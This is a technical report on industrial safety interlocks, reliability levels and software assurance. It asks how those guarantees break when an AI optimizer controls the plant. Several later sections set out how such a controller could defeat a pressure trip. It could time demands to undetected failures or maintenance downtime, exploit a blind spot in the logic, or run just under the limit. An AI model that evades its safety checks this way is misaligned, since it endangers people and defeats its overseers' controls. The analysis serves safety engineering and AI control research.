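# Safety interlocks designed for random failure, and what changes when the constrained system is an optimizer

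## What an interlock is, and why it is proposed as a model for AI safety

A safety interlock is a device or circuit that forces a machine or plant into a safe state, or blocks an action, when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Examples include a guard that, when lifted, stops a metal press and a circuit that shuts off the gas to a burner when the flame goes out. International standards grade such devices by how rarely they fail when needed, and the grades allow for worn parts and design mistakes. Some AI researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems. The difficulty is that, unlike a worn part or a design mistake, a capable AI system may take the limit into account when choosing its actions.

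Engineers use "interlock" in a narrow and a broad sense. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes interlocks from trips. A trip detects that the plant has passed a set point and returns it to a safe state, and it should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. An interlock in the narrow sense prevents an operator or controller from taking an action that might start a hazard, and it releases by itself once the condition clears. This report uses the broad sense, which covers both.

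### A reactor with a high-pressure trip

GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a vessel in which two liquids react and give off heat. One liquid enters through a feed valve, and cooling water around the vessel removes the heat. If the liquid enters too fast for the cooling to keep up, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up and the pressure rises. A blocked outlet can have the same result. In the textbook's scenario, the vessel ruptures and releases flammable gas, which explodes. To prevent this, a protective function closes the feed valve when either temperature or pressure passes its limit.

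Take only the pressure half of it, and suppose that the feed valve must close within two seconds once the vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Both figures come from an example in IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standards in this field (in its example the valve opens instead of closing). The complete protective action, from measurement to closed valve, is a safety function. It has these parts:

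- The sensor is a pressure transmitter on the vessel, which turns the pressure into an electrical signal.
- The logic compares that signal with the limit and, at 2.6 bar, orders the valve to close.
- The final element is the shut-off valve with its actuator, the part that does the physical work.

The safe state is the condition that all this aims at: feed shut, pressure back under the limit.

Each part of an interlock involves a design choice that is easy to overlook. A sensor protects only against what it measures, and HSE advises measuring the danger as directly as possible. Its example is the stirrer in a heat-producing reaction. If a blade falls off, the contents mix and cool poorly, but the shaft keeps turning at its usual speed. A speed sensor would miss the hazard even though its reading was correct, but a torque sensor would detect it.

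Designers must choose what the final element does when the power fails. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, describes the usual choice, "de-energize-to-trip". On the reactor, compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, and the logic has to keep an electrical signal on to maintain the air pressure. A cut wire or a lost air supply therefore shuts the valve. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary shutdown.

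The safe state depends on the chemistry. Shutting the feed is enough only if the material already in the vessel cannot raise the pressure much further. Margetts (1987), in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, describes a batch reactor whose trip opens a valve in the base and drops the entire contents into a tank of cold water, which quenches the reaction. A bursting disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure, backs up the trip. Some processes cannot be safely switched off. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process-plant standard (since replaced by a 2016 edition), notes that a safe state may exist only as long as something keeps controlling the process.

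### The controller and the safety system

The reactor also has a controller, which adjusts feed and cooling from minute to minute to make product. A separate safety system, called the safety instrumented system in process plants, carries out the safety functions. Margetts distinguishes the two by their use, noting that a safety system always has power but does nothing unless someone tests it or an emergency occurs, and then it has to work.

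The reactor's trip is a safety function that works "on demand", which IEC's 2003 text defines as one whose dangerous failure leads to a hazard only if the process or the controller also fails. So the vessel ruptures when something drives the pressure up and the trip does not respond. HSE accordingly counts failure of the controller as part of how an accident starts, and gives the controller no credit for reducing the risk.

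That reasoning requires the two systems to be independent, which in practice means keeping them separate. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guidance for plant owners, lists the reasons. Separation keeps one fault from disabling both systems. It also lets engineers change controllers, which they do far more often than they change safety systems, without touching the trip. It makes the safety system easier to validate and to secure against intruders, and it reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound.

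The degree of separation between the controller and the trip varies from plant to plant. In an air-gapped design, the trip has its own logic, network and engineering workstation, often from a different supplier. An "interfaced" design adds a simple data link between the two systems. In an "integrated" design, they share a network and sometimes the engineering workstation, but their logic remains in separate boxes. A "common" design puts control and safety in the same logic unit, where both programs may run on one processor. In 2017 the association found that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent and that "common" ones were still few. All of these designs can be certified under the general standard. But events in the controller can affect the trip through any component they share, and that matters more if the controller is an AI system with broad access to the plant's network.

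### Functional safety and its standards

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A vessel wall thick enough for any pressure the reaction can produce gives safety, but not functional safety, because nothing has to operate. The trip has to operate. Three standards matter here:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard, on which committees for particular industries build their own; its first part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).
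- IEC 61511 applies the general standard to process plants such as the reactor, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) covers the safety system there from specification to maintenance.
- IEC 62061 is the counterpart for machinery, most recently consolidated as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

Under all of them, a safety function has two requirements: what it must do and how dependably it must do it. In IEC's pressure-vessel example, the second requirement is to reduce risk by a factor of 150, which falls in the second of four grades of reliability. If the vessel would rupture once in ten years without the trip, it should rupture about once in 1,500 years with it. Proposing an interlock for an AI system involves the same kind of claim about how much the interlock reduces risk.

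### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the fullest such proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet strict safety standards, and argue that AI systems as dangerous as these should meet standards at least as strict. They also argue that testing alone cannot show that a system is safe, because testers may find no unsafe behaviour even when it exists. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

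"Guaranteed-safe AI" is the name for a family of approaches with three components. The example of an AI system running the reactor can illustrate each one.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the reactor, it would consist of equations that relate valve positions, temperatures and concentrations to the pressure a few seconds or minutes later, and that allow for what the engineers do not know. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that the pressure never exceeds 2.6 bar. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI system, or each of its outputs, against the specification, and returns a proof or at least an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so an error in the equations can make it invalid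 for the real reactor.

Dalrymple and colleagues make part of the link to interlocks explicit. They interpret the AI Safety Levels of the company Anthropic, which match precautions to a model's capabilities, as a version of the integrity levels in IEC 61508 and related standards. They also want a monitor that watches the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a trustworthy backup takes over the plant from the AI system and brings the process to a safe state. They add that switching off is not always safe, for example when the system is controlling a moving car. This arrangement has the same parts as the reactor trip (sensor, logic, final element and safe state), but it monitors the accuracy of a model instead of pressure. The verifier is more like HSE's narrow interlock, because it blocks an action beforehand, whereas a trip acts only once the pressure reaches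 its limit.

Interlock-type properties appeal as specifications because they are easy to state and check. A requirement that the pressure in a vessel stay below 2.6 bar involves one variable and one number, and anyone with a gauge can check it. If the pressure approaches the limit, there is a defined state to retreat to. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is harder to specify because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about the borderline cases. They also suggest early uses that resemble the pressure limit, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place and for a limited time. Engineers already use specifications like this routinely when designing automatic controllers, where they prove that a drone or robot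 will remain inside a safe region.

An interlock also doesn't require anyone to understand the controller. The trip on the reactor closes the valve at 2.6 bar whether a person, a simple circuit or a neural network caused the rise. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly claim that if the world model and verifier in their scheme establish that the output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. This is probably the strongest argument for applying the interlock model to systems whose inner workings researchers cannot yet read reliably.

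The paper adds in a footnote that a safety specification should be something a system can satisfy completely, so that beyond a certain point, optimising for it further gains nothing. For example, a reactor at 2.0 bar fully meets its pressure limit, and lowering the pressure to 1.5 bar would not meet it any better.

Because such a simple interlock limits only one variable, it covers only one hazard. That variable is often a stand-in for what people care about, as shaft speed was for good mixing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in can track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the stand-in, so a specification for a strong optimizer may need to be highly accurate.

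### Controllers that adapt

An adaptive optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective and changes them in response to whatever blocks it. It need not intend harm.

An ordinary pressure controller follows a fixed rule, such as closing the feed valve a little when the pressure rises above target, and restarts with the same rule after a trip, so it is not an optimizer. An AI system put in its place to increase the tonnes of product made per week would try settings, keep those that raise output and drop those that end in a shutdown. It may learn to run at a lower pressure, as the engineers hoped. It may also find a way of operating where the pressure goes above 2.6 bar and the trip does not fire. The objective alone does not rule out the second outcome. In guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, HSE called the use of a learning system for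 direct control of a process "novel" and asked for a specific assessment of the risks.

How much this should worry a plant owner depends on what the controller stands to gain, and there are three cases to keep apart.

The controller may have no incentive to bypass the interlock. If output is highest at 2.1 bar, below the limit, crossing the limit would gain nothing. The controller can still cause an accident through a faulty reading or a poor prediction, but such errors are independent of whether the trip is working. However, a trip that often fires without cause also reduces output, so a controller that could disable it would gain by doing so even if its best pressure were 2.1 bar.

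Alternatively, operating past the limit may serve the controller's objective. Suppose output keeps rising up to 2.9 bar. Any action that lets the pressure exceed 2.6 bar without a shutdown then scores better than one that does not, and an adaptive optimizer will tend towards such actions if it can find them. Any resulting harm would be a side effect, and a rupture would probably work against the objective, since a wrecked reactor produces nothing.

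The remaining possibility is a controller whose objective is to cause harm, perhaps because an intruder gave it that objective. Lost production would not deter this controller, and it could use any hazard in the plant, not just excess pressure.

These cases call for different evidence and different remedies. An AI system that gets around a limit to score well has not shown that it intends to injure people. Changing the objective so that it no longer rewards a pressure of 2.9 bar deals with a controller that is trying to increase output, but not with one that is trying to cause the explosion.

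IEC's overview sorts the dangerous failures of a safety function into two categories: random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as errors in specification, software or maintenance. The risk reduction claimed for the reactor's trip assumes that these categories cover all the dangerous failures, and that whatever drives the pressure up does so regardless of the state of the trip. An adaptive optimizer may not satisfy the second assumption. How much of the factor of 150 remains when the controller can choose what it does and when?

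## Random and systematic failure in the functional safety standards

Engineers estimate how often a trip's parts degrade and fail unnoticed, then use that rate to calculate the chance that the trip won't work when the pressure rises. The risk reduction claimed for the trip comes from this calculation. It excludes mistakes in design and software, which the standards address separately by prescribing how engineers must work.

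### Random hardware failures

A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. On the reactor, the shut-off valve may stick open, or the pressure transmitter may freeze at its last reading. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from many similar valves show how often it happens. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, under *Random Failure*, likewise states that the occurrence is unpredictable but the rate may be predictable, which allows engineers to calculate. Its definition also covers some human lapses, such as slips from tiredness during routine work.

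Only some of these failures weaken the protection. If the air line leaks, the spring shuts the feed valve and the plant loses production, which is a safe failure. A failure is dangerous if it would leave the feed open at 2.6 bar. The logic detects some dangerous failures, such as a transmitter's signal dropping to zero, and Carrone advises that the system should then go to its safe state. The rest stay hidden, because a trip does nothing for years and a stuck valve looks exactly like a working one. The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the rate of these dangerous undetected failures.

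Technicians find hidden failures by proof testing, in which they simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes. Carrone says such a test should cover, among other things, every input device, the set points, the response time and every path through a redundant design. T is the interval between tests. The usual calculation assumes that the trip is "as good as new" after each test, an assumption that Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* traces to Part 6 of IEC 61508.

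Suppose that λ is 0.01 a year for the whole chain of transmitter, logic and valve, and that technicians test it once a year. Just after a test, the probability that the trip has a hidden failure is zero. It then climbs in an almost straight line and reaches 0.01 just before the next test, when it drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a tooth is half its peak, and this average is the probability of failure on demand:

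PFDavg ≈ λT/2 = 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005

The straight line is an approximation that holds while λT is small. The exact result here is 0.00498.

The standards divide PFDavg into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs). Carrone gives the limits for functions that work on demand, and the last column lists their inverses.

| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
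| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

With a PFDavg of 0.005, the trip falls in SIL 2 and reduces risk by a factor of 200, more than the 150 that the pressure vessel needed. If the owner tests the trip only every second year, PFDavg doubles to 0.01 and the trip drops to SIL 1. Monthly tests would lower PFDavg to about 0.0004, although Carrone warns that frequent testing also gives people more chances to make mistakes.

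These bands apply where demands are rare (no more than one a year, according to Carrone). For functions that work continuously, the standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour.

What the plant owner wants to know is how often the vessel will rupture. Suppose something drives the pressure past its limit once in ten years:

Hazard frequency = demand rate × PFDavg = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

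That is one rupture in 2,000 years of operation, compared with one in ten years without the trip. The multiplication is valid only if the timing of the demand is independent of the condition of the trip. The average probability of failure applies to a demand that comes on a random day, but may not apply to one timed for a particular day.

### A second channel and common-cause failure

The owner can add a second transmitter, logic unit and valve so that either channel can stop the feed by itself, and protection is lost only if both fail. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00003.

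Multiplying the two averages gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because the two probabilities rise together during the year and peak just before the test. Even channels that fail independently are therefore more likely to be out of action in the same weeks.

Real channels also share causes of failure. Both transmitters may connect to the vessel through one pipe, which can clog. The same technician may calibrate both of them wrongly, or the same batch of faulty seals may have gone into both valves. The usual model represents such common-cause failures by a fraction β (beta) of λ that disables both channels at once. With β at 5%:

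PFDavg ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.00003 + 0.00025 = 0.00028

The first term is the chance that both channels fail separately, and the second is the chance of a shared failure. Their sum puts the trip in SIL 3 and lowers the hazard frequency to 0.000028 a year, or one rupture in about 36,000 years. Nine-tenths of the remaining failure probability comes from the 5% of failures that the channels share. Carrone likewise notes that common causes usually account for most failures of redundant systems.

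A third channel with the same β would only lower the figure from 0.00028 to 0.00025. Halving β would lower it to 0.00016 without an extra channel, so a separate pipe and a different make of transmitter help more than another copy of the same equipment. But β is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare in any one plant. IEC provides a method in an annex to Part 6 of the general standard, but the annex's title limits it to hardware-related common causes.

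### Systematic faults

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. According to Carrone, a computer that measured the rocket's position shut down after trying to fit a number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. Nothing had worn out. The backup computer gave no protection because its hardware and software were identical, and it had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements.

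A systematic fault is an error in specification, design, software or procedure that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause. Replacing the failed part with another of the same kind would leave the fault in place.

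The reactor trip could have a fault like this. Suppose the programmer tries to filter out electrical noise by making the logic discard any reading more than 0.3 bar away from the last one it accepted. When the pressure rises slowly, each reading is close to the one before and the valve shuts at 2.6 bar as intended. In a fast runaway, the pressure jumps by more than 0.3 bar between two readings. The logic discards the new reading and every later one, because they are all even further from the last accepted value, and the valve stays open. The trip will still pass its test every year if technicians raise the test signal slowly.

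If one runaway in twenty is that fast, the fault adds 0.05 to the probability of failure on demand, ten times what the hardware contributes. The hazard frequency rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0055 a year, and the trip performs at SIL 1. Adding a second channel that runs the same program does not reduce the 0.05.

The standards cannot simply include the 0.05, because nobody knows it. Engineers would remove the fault if they knew of it, and until they find it they cannot say what share of runaways will trigger it. Failure records help little, since one program's mistakes reveal little about another's. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, quotes two standards to this effect. The aviation standard DO-178C states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The American military standard MIL-STD-882E states that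 historical data cannot provide the failure probability of a software function.

All software faults are systematic, because software does not wear out and the same program in the same state gives the same output for the same input. For this reason, according to Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software. But systematic faults still add to the real failure rate of a safety function, so Kläs and colleagues think it is worth trying to estimate how often operation will trigger the faults that remain. They think this is especially true for components based on machine learning, where such faults are likely to remain and techniques for estimating their effects exist.

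The standards prescribe methods of work instead of a failure rate. These methods become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) required of the safety function rises. In Carrone's account, even SIL 1 calls for a quality system, documented and repeatable processes, thorough checking and independent assessment. The recommended techniques for software include modular design, limits on module size, and code that checks whether its inputs are in the expected range.

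An element developed in this way receives a "systematic capability", graded from 1 to 4 to match the SILs. The definitions part of the general standard (IEC, 2010) defines it as a level of confidence that systematic faults have been avoided or controlled well enough for the given SIL. A draft of the next edition, which IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

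A SIL 2 certificate for the reactor trip thus combines a calculated figure for the hardware with a judgement about the quality of the engineering. Carrone acknowledges that the choice of methods for each level rests on value judgements, and that following those methods carefully doesn't guarantee the target failure rate. He adds that a team that did reach the target could not prove that it had.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a way to interpret the judgement as the probability that the software contains no faults. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of this, and believes that the software would fail on one demand in a hundred if it did have a fault. The chance of failure on a random demand is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Because fault-free software never fails, this software has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, compared with about 90% for a program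 known to fail on one demand in 10,000. The paper proposes an experiment to check this theory, but the theory still depends on someone being able to justify the initial 99%.

### Programs written independently

Two copies of one program share every fault. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having different people write two or three different programs and letting them vote. Its promised benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If each fails on one input in a thousand, two independent programs should fail together on one input in a million.

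In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation.

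Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, so that a common test set would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. For each case, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

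Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, though the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post by Shape of Code, gives about 127 as the number of shared failures expected from the individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, though 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

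As far as anyone can tell, the students had not copied from each other. Coincident failures occurred between the two universities as well as within them. The failures seem to have coincided because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. One part required the program to detect whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle measured at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in total, about half of which involved two or more programs.

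Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They had tested only one application, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

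Forty years later, the main finding has held up with AI coding agents as the programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same specification, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the model or the language helped less than one might hope. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake appeared in all three languages.

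Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Those 419 failures probably came from the shared mistake, since each language also had exactly 419 cases on which at least two programs failed. As with the two-channel trip, redundancy removes most of the separate failures, but the shared ones limit how far the total can fall.

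However, the floor has no counterpart to β that an engineer could look up beforehand. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make redundant channels different. Software may need something equivalent.

### Testing with random demands

One direct way to estimate software's probability of failure without knowing its faults is to test it on a large number of demands. For the reactor, a simulator would generate thousands of runaways at random and feed the resulting pressure readings to the logic. If the logic signals the valve to close every time, the engineers gain some confidence that its probability of failure is low.

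If the software fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is no worse than 1 in 10,000, engineers need n large enough that a worse program would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, they set 0.9999ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000 demands without a failure. The 95% means that a program worse than 1 in 10,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the tested program is 95% likely to be good enough.

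The number of tests needed at this confidence is about three divided by the claimed probability, so the lower-risk end of SIL 1 (0.01) needs about 300. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 46,000 tests for the 1-in-10,000 claim, within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 in Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They mention the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where the target of 1 in 10,000 applied to a hardwired backup. The software-based primary protection had a target of 1 in 1,000.

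Testing becomes impractical well before it can demonstrate the strictest requirements. For aircraft systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the target is about one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates. Combining several programs does not solve the problem, because no experiment can justify the assumption that they fail independently at these rates.

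*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an older result by Littlewood and Wright on how to treat a failure during the tests. After the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. The paper's example starts from the belief that every probability of failure per demand is equally likely. After 4,602 successes, the software then has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. With one failure on the record, the same assurance requires about 9,200 successes.

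All these numbers also depend on the tests being independent of each other. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor slightly doubts this, for example with a 5% suspicion that successes come in clusters. In their worst-case analysis, confidence in the software grows as successes accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run of successes may be a sign that the tests are too easy or that the program checking the answers is wrong. In the extreme case, software that misses its 1-in-10,000 target can have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, no matter how many there are.

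With the reactor's noise filter, for example, the faulty trip will pass 30,000 tests, or 30 million, if the simulator generates only slow rises in pressure. To prevent this, engineers draw the tests from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of demand occurs in service. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be exactly as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in real operation. For a reactor that has a runaway once in ten years, the profile has to come mostly from models and expert opinion.

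Outside the profile, test results carry no weight. Kläs and colleagues recommend assuming the worst there, a failure probability of 1. If q is the share of demands that fall outside what the engineers tested, the overall probability of failure is at most

p(1−q) + q

In their example, a component that recognises stop signs may miss no more than 0.2% of them. If an estimated 0.05% of its encounters lie outside the tested conditions, the tests must show a miss rate of about 0.15%. The effect on the reactor trip is more severe because its target is lower. Suppose 30,000 tests support a p of 0.0001, but 1% of real runaways are of a kind the simulator never produced. The bound rises to 0.0101, about a hundred times higher, and further tests from the same simulator can barely lower it.

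### What the figures assume

The calculations for hardware and software rest on three assumptions about how the reactor and its trip meet each other:

- Demands arise independently of faults in the trip. Without this, the hazard frequency is not the product of demand rate and PFDavg. Ordinary events can already break the assumption, such as a power surge that stops the cooling pump and damages the pressure transmitter at the same time.
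- Inputs in service follow the expected profile. The 30,000 tests support a claim of 1 in 10,000 only for the mix of slow and fast runaways that the simulator produced.
- Nobody acts on knowledge of a fault. Fast runaways make up one in twenty because of the chemistry and the equipment, and the trip's blind spot has no influence on that share. A person or a controller that discovered the blind spot could cause fast runaways on purpose, and the share could then be anything up to all of them.

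## How the numbers change when the controller chooses the demand

A controller that sets the reactor's pressure can choose when to exceed the limit, and may choose a time when the trip is not working. How much of the trip's 200-fold risk reduction is lost depends on the kind of fault. The rate at which parts wear out limits the controller's opportunities, but the controller can use the same design mistake repeatedly.

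The case against the claimed figure rests on three premises:

1. The claimed risk reduction assumes that demands are independent of faults in the trip.
2. If passing the limit serves an optimizer's objective, its demands will depend on what it knows about those faults.
3. The trip has faults that an optimizer could find.

If all of these hold, the claimed figure is no longer an upper limit on how often the vessel ruptures.

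In their teaching slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand prefer PFDavg for functions that operate independently of the controller. In their example, a storage tank overfills if the controller wrongly opens a valve, but the controller does not choose when this failure happens.

The slides also define PFDavg as the fraction of time the safety function is down. For the reactor, 0.005 comes to about 44 hours a year, averaged over many years. In 99 years out of 100 the trip is never down, and in the remaining year it is down for about six months on average, until the next test. A runaway on a random day has a 1 in 200 chance of falling in such a period, but a controller that waits for one can make sure the runaway happens while the trip is down.

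### A controller that cannot see the faults

A plant engineer might reply that demands stay independent of the trip's condition as long as the controller has no information about it. The failures that contribute most to PFDavg are hidden. If neither the diagnostics nor the technicians have detected a stuck valve, the controller presumably hasn't either, so its demands would coincide with a failed trip no more often than chance allows.

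This reply is correct, but it leaves out how often the controller creates a demand. The table shows how the single-channel trip performs as demands at random times become more frequent, with λ at 0.01 a year and annual tests. These figures and the later ones for the reactor are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.

| Demands | Demand rate × PFDavg | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
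| Once a year | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| Once a month | 0.06 | 0.0092 |
| Once a week | 0.26 | 0.0098 |

The simple product in the middle column goes wrong when demands are frequent, because the vessel cannot rupture more often than the trip fails. With d as the demand rate, the last column uses

Hazard frequency = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)]

which levels off at λ. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the same reason for the general standard's switch to failures per hour when demands are frequent: a demand will probably arrive before anyone can bring the plant to a safe state. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the standard's division between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary, and derives an average PFD that depends on the demand rate.

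A controller with no information about whether the trip works can therefore do nearly as much damage as one with full information, but with monthly demands, the trip would shut the plant down about 1,300 times for each time it turned out to be dead. A controller trying to increase output would be unlikely to accept so many shutdowns, though one whose objective is to cause harm might.

One easier way to learn when the trip is unavailable is to read the maintenance schedule. Lundteigen and Rausand separate hidden downtime from known downtime, such as repairs during which the plant keeps running. In one of their examples, each of two redundant channels fails dangerously about once in a million hours, technicians test them once a year, and a repair takes a month. If the owner disconnects both channels for the repair, known downtime contributes 0.00146 to the probability of failure and hidden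 downtime only 0.0000256. Anyone with access to the schedule could then see more than 98% of the downtime. Stopping the process during repairs removes the contribution from known downtime.

The controller may also detect that the trip's pressure transmitter has frozen, if a data link gives it that reading alongside its own. But a diagnostic program could make the same comparison and shut off the feed. As a rule, any evidence of a failed trip that reaches the controller should reach the diagnostics first.

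### A controller that gains nothing from high pressure

The second premise fails if output peaks below the limit, for example at 2.1 bar. Intervening on the objective can therefore work, but the owner has to know where output peaks and whether the peak will move when the feed or the catalyst changes.

Even then, the demand rate may not stay at once in ten years. Suppose that output is highest at 2.5 bar and the limit is 2.6 bar. The optimizer gains nothing by crossing the limit, but it will run the reactor at 2.5 bar, where a small disturbance can push the pressure over. Human operators might have kept a wider margin out of caution, which is not part of the objective. If demands rise to one a year, the hazard frequency rises from 0.0005 to 0.0037 a year, even if the optimizer never searches for faults.

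The owner can see the demand rate rise. *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security* (Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo, 2018) includes monitoring the demand rate among the normal tasks of functional safety, and a trip that fires ten times as often as expected will stand out after a few years. A controller that waits until the trip has failed would leave no such sign, because the trip might not fire once before the vessel ruptures.

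Whether existing AI systems look for such gaps is an empirical question, but the argument applies to any controller that gains from passing the limit and is capable enough to find a way.

### Logic small enough to verify

The third premise is easiest to dispute for a program as simple as a pressure trip, which compares one number with another and may have no faults. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety functions, treats a program as a design for a computation and notes that such designs often contain errors. But it adds that commercial tools can demonstrably rule out run-time errors such as division by zero or a number too large for its format, the error that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

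If the logic is small enough, engineers can go further and test every input. Suppose the trip receives pressure as one of 4,096 values. A plain comparison with 2.6 bar has 4,096 possible inputs. The faulty noise filter also depends on the last reading it accepted, which makes about 16.8 million combinations. A computer testing 100,000 combinations a second would finish in less than three minutes. The combinations include the case where the last accepted reading was 2.2 bar, the new one is 2.7 bar, and the valve stays open.

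Unlike the 30,000 random tests, an exhaustive test does not depend on an operational profile. If the logic gives the right answer for every input, it will still do so when the controller chooses the inputs.

The objection therefore holds for the logic, provided that the engineers check it against the right requirement. A tool that compares the program with its written specification would accept the noise filter if the specification included it. Verifying the logic also rules out only one set of faults, because the logic is only part of the safety function. The controller could still exploit weaknesses in the sensor, the valve and the choice of what to measure.

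### Waiting for a part to fail

Now take a controller that gains from passing the limit and can tell immediately when the trip is dead, but has no way to make it fail. In the worst case, it turns every dangerous failure into a rupture. (The baseline calculation likewise counts every demand on a dead trip as a rupture, although a real vessel might survive.) The trip fails dangerously 0.01 times a year, so the hazard frequency rises from 0.0005 to at most 0.01, or from one rupture in 2,000 years to one in 100. The ratio is

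λ / (d × λT/2) = 2/(dT) = 2/(0.1 × 1) = 20

The failure rate cancels out. More reliable parts lower both hazard frequencies, but the factor of 20 between them remains.

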